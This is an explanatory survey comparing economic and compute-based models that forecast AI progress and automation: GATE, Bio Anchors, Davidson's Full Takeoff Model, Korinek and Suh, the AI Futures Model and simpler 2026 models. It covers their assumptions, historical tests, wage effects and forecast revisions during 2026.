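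The GATE paper nevertheless concludes that people should become somewhat more inclined to think that the world invests too little in AI, while weighing this against AI's harms. This inference seems weak, because such a large gap between modeled and actual investment is also evidence against the model, and GATE's automation function, on which the returns depend, is mostly assumed. Golub questions whether companies underinvest in AI research, since they don't bear the full cost of its dangers and may overspend to win a monopoly, and GATE assigns no cost to those dangers or to that overspending.

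### Objections from both sides

Epoch AI recommends reading GATE's results qualitatively and says that they are conditional on the model's assumptions and aren't Epoch AI's own forecasts. Potlogea and Ho also defend the model by noting that critics attack it from both directions.

GATE leaves out much of what slows new technology down. Companies need time to reorganise their work around AI, and regulators may require people in some jobs, such as judges and lawyers. Physical tasks need robots, but according to its announcement, GATE lets software alone replace people in every task. GATE also leaves out market power. A company with few competitors might limit the supply of digital workers to keep prices high, which would slow output growth.

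A in the production equation never rises, so AI in the model can't discover better medicines, materials or ways to run a factory. The *GATE* paper says this might make its estimates too conservative. For many parameter values, letting AI speed up general technological progress would make growth so explosive that the planner's problem becomes very hard to analyse.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, makes a stronger version of this objection. He thinks GATE's assumptions effectively ignore superhuman AI, which might build chip factories much more quickly or find a way around the existing supply chain. When he ran the online version's 95th-percentile scenario, the results were much less aggressive than his own median expectation. He couldn't find settings that reproduced his views, though he spent only about three hours on the review and skimmed some sections.

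Some critics argue that GATE predicts growth that is too fast and others that it is too slow, but their objections apply to different periods. Slow adoption and a shortage of robots matter most in the first years, when GATE already predicts 23% growth. Superhuman research and general technological progress matter most after AI can do a large share of all work. GATE could therefore greatly overestimate growth in the 2020s and underestimate it afterward, so the two errors would not cancel out.

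### Testing the model against history

The easiest historical test for a model is to match the level of some quantity in its starting year. A harder test is to reproduce a past growth rate. The hardest is to predict data that nobody used to set the model's parameters, and only passing this test shows that the model can forecast.

Most of GATE's starting values match current levels because its developers entered them as inputs. They set A so that output equals $110 trillion, and took the labour force, chip price-performance and the largest training run from outside estimates. The planner chooses investment from the first year, however, and the model gives $25 trillion, compared with its own estimate of $200 billion for current spending on compute.

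GATE also matches the growth rates of hardware and software efficiency, but only because its developers chose θ to fit them. It doesn't reproduce the past growth of the world economy. With A constant and no further automation, output would eventually grow only as fast as the population, at 0.25% a year, compared with the actual 3%. Its close match to the chip stock's growth in 2025 doesn't count as a success, because it comes from two errors that cancel and assumes investment of $200 billion, which the planner never chooses.

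Epoch AI doesn't appear to have compared GATE with past performance, which would be the most demanding test of the model. The *GATE* paper leaves that comparison to future work. It suggests adding wages and interest rates to the model, because market prices respond to expectations and could reveal errors early.

A simpler test would replace the planner's choices with what companies actually invested each year. Researchers could start the model in 2015 with only the data available then, and compare its predictions for compute, automation and output with what had happened by 2025. This would separate errors in the planner from errors in the rest of the model. It would provide little evidence about the later stages of automation, but it could show whether GATE's links from spending to compute and from compute to output have been accurate so far.

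## How other models combine the same parts

GATE is one of several models that forecast AI development from effective compute. Each needs rules for hardware efficiency, software efficiency, spending and capability. For each of these quantities, the modeller can fix its path in advance or let the model calculate it from events in the simulation. This choice affects the forecasts at least as much as the individual numbers do.

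### Bio Anchors and its fixed trends

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, usually known as Bio Anchors, fixes everything in advance. It estimates how much compute would train transformative AI with 2020 algorithms, and then looks for the year in which a developer could afford that much effective compute:

effective compute = dollars × FLOP per dollar × software efficiency

Cotra assumed that FLOP per dollar would double every 2.5 years and that better algorithms would halve the compute requirement every two to three years. She also assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that this cost would then double every two years until it reached about 1% of US output.

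| Trend | Cotra's yearly factor | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 1.32 | 1.33 for whole AI supercomputers, 1.49 for chips sold from 2023 to 2025 |
| Software efficiency | 1.26–1.41 | 2.7 or 6 for language models, with wide ranges |
| Cost of the largest run, after 2025 | 1.41 | 1.9 for the hardware cost of leading AI supercomputers |

Her hardware rate has proved accurate. Her software rate was much too low if the later estimates are even roughly right. At her rates, software efficiency would rise 3- to 6-fold in five years, compared with about 140-fold if it grew by a factor of 2.7 a year.

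Together, Cotra's three trends multiply effective compute by about 2.5 a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) makes the same kind of calculation with recent data and gets a factor of about 10, which it describes as conservative. GATE's full-automation requirement is 10.8 orders of magnitude above its initial training run. Growth of that size would take between 26 and 29 years at Cotra's rates and 11 years at a factor of 10 a year.

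Cotra's median date for transformative AI was around 2050. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast with a short review of earlier methods, says forecasts based on the brain's computing power have a "surprisingly good track record". This refers mainly to older predictions, such as those Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg made around 2000 that human-level AI would arrive in the late 2020s. The assessment is generous, since those dates hadn't passed and Hans Moravec's prediction for 2010 had already failed.

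Updating the three trends would bring Cotra's date forward but wouldn't make it reliable. The 2026 retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* points out that her compute requirement is a weighted average of several guesses. The fixed trends also can't respond to anything AI does. If AI doubled the speed of chip research in 2030, Bio Anchors would still project hardware improving at the same rate in 2031.

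### The Full Takeoff Model

Davidson kept Cotra's compute requirement but replaced her fixed trends with a feedback loop. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the model's core is three production functions, one each for ordinary goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines capital, human labour and effective compute. Population and general productivity grow at fixed rates.

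A larger training run lets AI do more tasks, and the available chips run AI workers on those tasks. Some of these workers do research, which makes hardware and software more efficient. Others produce goods, which raises output and the money available for chips. Once investors "wake up" to AI's economic potential, they also spend a larger share of output on AI. The efficiency gains and extra spending make the next training run larger.

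GATE's AI workers do no research. Its planner also chooses how much to invest, whereas Davidson assumes how fast investment rises.

Davidson asked how long AI would take to go from automating 20% of cognitive tasks to automating all of them, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2020. A task counts as automated if AI can do it, there are enough chips to run the AI, and companies could profitably adopt it within a year. Tasks making up 20% were worth about $10 trillion a year, because world output was around $100 trillion and about half of it paid for labour. Davidson calls the 20% starting point fairly arbitrary, but a few successes such as self-driving cars could be enough to reach 5%, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy.

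His best guess is that full automation needs four orders of magnitude more effective training compute than 20% automation, though he finds anything from one to eight plausible. He then estimated the time to cross this gap in several steps:

| Method | Time from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation with human investment only | 8 years |
| Full model with human investment only | 12 years |
| Full model with AI doing research and other work | 5 years |
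| Median when the parameters are uncertain | 4 years |
| The same, if AI research may be easier to automate than other work | 3 years |

In the simple calculation, effective compute initially grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. Growth slows to 0.4 once developers can no longer raise the share of the world's chips used for the largest training run. The average is about 0.5, so growing by four orders of magnitude takes eight years. The full model adds bottlenecks, which lengthen the time to 12 years. If AI also does research and other work, average growth rises from 0.33 to 0.8 orders of magnitude a year.

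The fourth step is shorter partly because the gap can't be larger than the distance from today's largest run to full automation. When Davidson drew parameters at random, an easy requirement for full automation therefore ruled out a large gap, and the median gap fell to about 3.3 orders of magnitude. With an easy requirement, developers also reach the gap while the largest run still uses a small share of the world's chips, so they can cross much of it by raising that share.

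The final median was 2.9 years, with a 10% chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10% chance of more than 12.5. Davidson's own estimate had almost the same median but a wider range, 0.3 to 20 years, because the model leaves out sudden jumps in ability and delays in training and deploying AI. The median also depends on many guesses. Changing the size of the gap alone could make it several times shorter or longer, and Davidson describes the evidence for that size as weak.

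Davidson's comparison gives both models the same compute requirement, and the median date for full automation of cognitive work is 2043 in his model and 2053 in Bio Anchors. He attributes the difference to higher spending on training, AI's help with research, and the option of using a great deal of compute to run AI. The model's online description gives slightly different medians, 2045 for the date and 3.6 years for the passage.

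New data have since moved the date about as much as the feedback loop did. The AI Futures Project reports that the model gave 2040 with Davidson's chosen settings, but gives the late 2020s or early 2030s when updated for faster growth in compute and algorithms. GATE's median settings give 2034.

### Korinek and Suh on wages

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) studies how automation affects output and wages. Its model of technology is very simple: tasks differ in complexity, and the most complex task that machines can do rises at a fixed rate as computing power grows. Neither investment nor research changes that rate, although people can still save and build up capital.

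A simplified version shows their main point. Suppose machines and people are equally good at automated tasks, capital does a share f of all tasks, and people do the rest. With ρ as the substitution parameter between tasks, the wage is

w = ((1 − f) × Y / L)^(1 − ρ)

where Y / L is output per worker. Automation raises output but shrinks 1 − f, the share of tasks left to people. If automation rises from 50% to 75% of tasks, that share halves, so output per worker must double to keep wages from falling. If output per worker rises only 1.5-fold, wages fall by 38% with GATE's ρ of −0.65. The formula holds until the wage falls to the cost of a machine that does the same work.

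Wages depend on how many very complex tasks exist. If task complexity has an upper limit, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse, though wages can start falling earlier if automation outpaces the growth of capital. But if enough tasks are always too complex for machines, wages can keep rising forever.

For example, suppose the share of tasks with complexity above x is x^(−k), and the maximum complexity machines can handle grows 8.3-fold each year, in line with recent growth in effective compute. With k = 0.01, the share of tasks left to humans shrinks by about 2% a year, and 3% annual growth in output per worker is enough to raise wages. With k = 0.1, the share shrinks at a continuous rate of 21% a year, and ordinary growth in output per worker is far too slow to raise wages.

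GATE's default curve has an upper limit, so it assumes that people eventually run out of work. Korinek and Suh instead explore whether this happens, which seems right given how little anyone knows about the hardest tasks. The weakness of their approach is that the assumed rate alone determines the date of automation. They also find that wages can be higher if automation speeds up general technological progress, and lower if a scarce resource such as land limits growth.

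### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. Its AI Futures Model extrapolates from what AI systems can already do instead of using comparisons with the brain. It focuses mainly on software research inside a leading AI company. The model uses assumed paths for the company's chips and human workforce, and AI affects only software.

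As in GATE, effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, S. The equation for software also has a familiar form:

growth rate of S = S^(−β) × T × X

Here β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. T is "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. X is the rate at which the company can carry out experiments:

X = (α × E^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

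E is experiment compute, L is coding labour, and α is the weight on compute. Both inputs have diminishing returns. Ten times the experiment compute counts as 4.5 times, and 100 times the coding labour counts as 10 times. The default ρ of −0.155 makes compute and coding labour slight complements.

AI adds to coding labour as effective compute grows. The share of coding tasks it can do follows an S-shaped curve, and the tasks it can't yet do limit the benefit of automating the others. Even with unlimited coding labour, the company would be short of compute for experiments. The modellers' 90% range for how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research is 2-fold to about 200-fold, which reflects how little data they had.

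Better research taste can keep speeding up progress after coding stops limiting it. In the original version, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile had 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher. AI's taste grows as a power of effective compute, C^m, and AI takes over from human researchers once its taste exceeds theirs. After that, if chips and coding stay fixed, the growth rate of S is proportional to S^(m − β). Better taste alone therefore makes progress accelerate if m is greater than β, which is a version of the threshold that applies to automated research labour.

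In the median case of December 2025, m was too small for successive doublings of AI's contribution to research to get shorter. Each doubling took 20% longer than the one before, which implies that β is about 26% larger than m. The doublings did get shorter in 38% of simulations. The modellers had no good measurements of AI's research taste, so they estimated its growth from how fast AI had moved through the human range on other tasks. Their forecasts for the later stages depend heavily on this indirect estimate.

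### From time horizons to a date

The model's first major milestone is the Automated Coder. At this point a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The next is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which makes human researchers unnecessary too.

To estimate the effective compute that an Automated Coder needs, the modellers related METR's time horizons to effective compute, guessed how long a horizon an Automated Coder would have, and extended the trend to that length. Going from one hour to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 11 doublings, which is five years at 5.5 months per doubling or 3.7 years at four months.

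The modellers also expect each doubling of the time horizon to need less effective compute than the last, because an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length has no finite time horizon. The size of this reduction is very uncertain, and changing this assumption alone can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The required horizon is just as uncertain, since nobody knows whether a month of work at 80% reliability is enough or whether AI needs a horizon of many years.

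### Why the forecasts moved in 2026

The AI Futures Model initially made the group's forecasts later. With Eli Lifland's median settings, the model behind *AI 2027* could forecast a superhuman coder in January 2027, while the new model forecast one in December 2031. The largest part of this difference, about two years, arose because the new model gave partly automated research a smaller effect. The old model had left out diminishing returns and contained a bug that exaggerated early speed-ups.

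During 2026 the forecasts moved the other way:

| Forecast | Milestone | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder, median | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder, median | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder, median | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

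AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change to METR's revised test suite and to new models that continued the fast trend since 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, the lower requirement moves his forecast about six months earlier if the trend is a plain exponential.

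*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) made the model depend less on time horizons. It added two other ways to find the compute requirement, one using AI company revenue and the other using "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

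The starting value for uplift is a weak point because estimates of it differ widely. A METR study measured uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which is probably an underestimate because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4. With the other two settings unchanged, an uplift of 1.2 gives a date of May 2029, and an uplift of 4 gives September 2027.

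The modellers were somewhat encouraged that all three methods gave similar dates. But the same people chose the parameters for all three, and they acknowledge that their existing views may have unconsciously biased them. The August version also simulates training runs explicitly, so software improvements take effect only after the company trains a new model. This made very fast takeoffs less likely.

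The November revision followed METR's investigation of research at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused this, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On that guess, the speed-up from AI was about 1.7-fold (1 plus 80% of the extra 0.9).

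Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, compared this with their forecasts from less than three months earlier. Even the most aggressive forecast, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7-fold by November. When they kept only the simulations that matched this speed-up, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher became February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. All the forecasters now expect this milestone in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development.

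A surprise this large is good evidence that the model was wrong somewhere, but the forecasters couldn't establish where. Filtering the simulations is a sensible correction if the parameters were wrong. But if the equations were wrong, the few simulations that match may do so for the wrong reasons, and their later dates mean little. The evidence also comes from only one company, and the share due to AI is METR's guess. Even a real 1.7-fold speed-up wouldn't show that progress had passed the threshold for sustained acceleration, since it could be a one-time jump.

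In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the revision but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam objected to the data behind such forecasts. He wrote that the length of real research tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict.

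Naam's data and METR's cover different companies and measure different things, so they don't directly contradict each other. Benchmark scores can rise quickly while AI improves slowly at messy internal work. The AI Futures Model depends on AI doing that messy work, so data like Naam's seem more relevant to it than another year of benchmark scores.

### Simpler models from 2026

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model at the time. At current rates of compute growth and algorithmic progress, its median date for more than 99% automation of AI research is late 2032. In most simulations, AI becomes 1,000 to 10 million times more efficient by 2035 without complete automation of coding or superhuman research taste. Very capable AI by the mid-2030s therefore still depends on compute and algorithms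 continuing to improve quickly, but not on the most uncertain parts of the AI Futures Model.

Two theoretical models give reason to doubt that one variable can represent software. Chan and colleagues consider two extreme cases. In one, better software only reduces the compute needed to run AI, so a company gets more AI researchers of the same ability. In the other, it only makes training more efficient, so the company gets better AI researchers from the same chips. They base the first doubling of software quality on an estimate that training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, or grows 6.3-fold a year, which is about three times GATE's yearly factor.

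*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* finds that gains in efficiency and capability affect research differently. In its model, total research capacity can't exceed human labour plus effective compute. Greater capability lets AI use its compute on more tasks, but it doesn't add workers. Sustained acceleration therefore requires efficiency gains, which have the same effect as increasing the number of AI researchers. GATE and the Full Takeoff Model use one software variable for both efficiency and capability, so neither can represent a period in which AI becomes much more capable without needing less compute to run.

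Forethought's model of a software intelligence explosion isolates software more than the other models do, because it holds the stock of chips fixed. The model starts when AI takes over AI research, which immediately speeds up software progress by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. Later progress depends on the returns to research, r, which range from 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2. The model allows 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of further efficiency gains, compared with 4 or 5 in GATE. Using GATE's ceiling in Forethought's model would rule out most of the explosion.

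### Halving software progress

A small calculation shows how fixed trends and feedback respond to the same change. In both versions, physical training compute grows 4.1-fold a year and software efficiency starts out growing at 70% a year. The fixed-trend version keeps that rate forever. In the feedback version,

growth rate of S = g₀ × S^(−0.32) × C^0.25

where C is effective training compute relative to its starting level. The first exponent is GATE's and makes ideas harder to find. The second represents AI's growing contribution to research, with a value that roughly reproduces the AI Futures Model's median case. Neither version has a ceiling. Halving software progress means starting both at 35% instead of 70%.

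| Outcome | Fixed trends, 70% | Fixed trends, 35% | Feedback, 70% | Feedback, 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years to gain 5 orders of magnitude | 5.5 | 6.5 | 4.2 | 5.1 |
| Years to gain 10 orders of magnitude | 10.9 | 13.1 | 7.0 | 8.3 |
| Orders of magnitude gained in 8 years | 7.3 | 6.1 | 12.1 | 9.5 |

With fixed trends, the delay grows in proportion to the distance, from 1.1 years to 2.2. With feedback, the first five orders of magnitude take 0.9 years longer, but the next five take only about 0.4 years longer, because AI is by then doing so much research and slower progress has left more of the easy ideas for later.

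Feedback makes the date of a distant milestone less sensitive to the initial software rate, but it makes the level of AI on a given date more sensitive. Halving the rate lowers that level after eight years by 2.6 orders of magnitude with feedback and 1.2 without it. Forecasting how capable AI will be in 2034 therefore requires a more accurate estimate of the initial software rate than forecasting when AI will automate research.

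In both versions, growth in physical compute reduces the effect of slower software progress on waiting times. If the largest training run stopped growing, halving software progress would double every waiting time, with or without feedback.

### The models side by side

Of the models below, only the Full Takeoff Model lets research done by AI improve both hardware and software while AI's economic output pays for more compute. The AI Futures Model describes software research in more detail but takes the supply of chips as given.

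| Model | Hardware efficiency | Software efficiency | Spending on compute | Capability | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors (2020) | Fixed trend | Fixed trend | Fixed trend up to a cap | A compute requirement based on biology | Median around 2050 for transformative AI |
| Full Takeoff Model (2023) | Research by people and AI | Research by people and AI | Rises with output and investors' interest | Share of tasks, with a best-guess gap of 4 orders of magnitude | About 3 years from 20% to 100% automation |
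| Korinek and Suh (2024) | Part of one fixed rate of automation | Part of the same rate | No separate spending on compute, though saving adds capital | Complexity of the hardest automated task | Wages rise or collapse, depending on the hardest tasks |
| GATE (2025) | Depends on research spending | Depends on research spending | A planner chooses it | Share of tasks, with a default gap of 5.9 orders of magnitude | 23% world growth in 2027 |
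| Forethought's software model (2025) | Fixed | Research by AI | None, since chips are fixed | Follows software | About a 60% chance that progress accelerates after the initial jump |
| AI Futures Model (2025–2026) | Part of an assumed path for compute | Research by people and AI | Part of the same path | Coding ability and research taste | Forecasters expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 |
| METR's simpler model (2026) | Part of assumed compute growth | Responds to automated research | Part of the same growth | Share of AI research automated | More than 99% automation in late 2032 |
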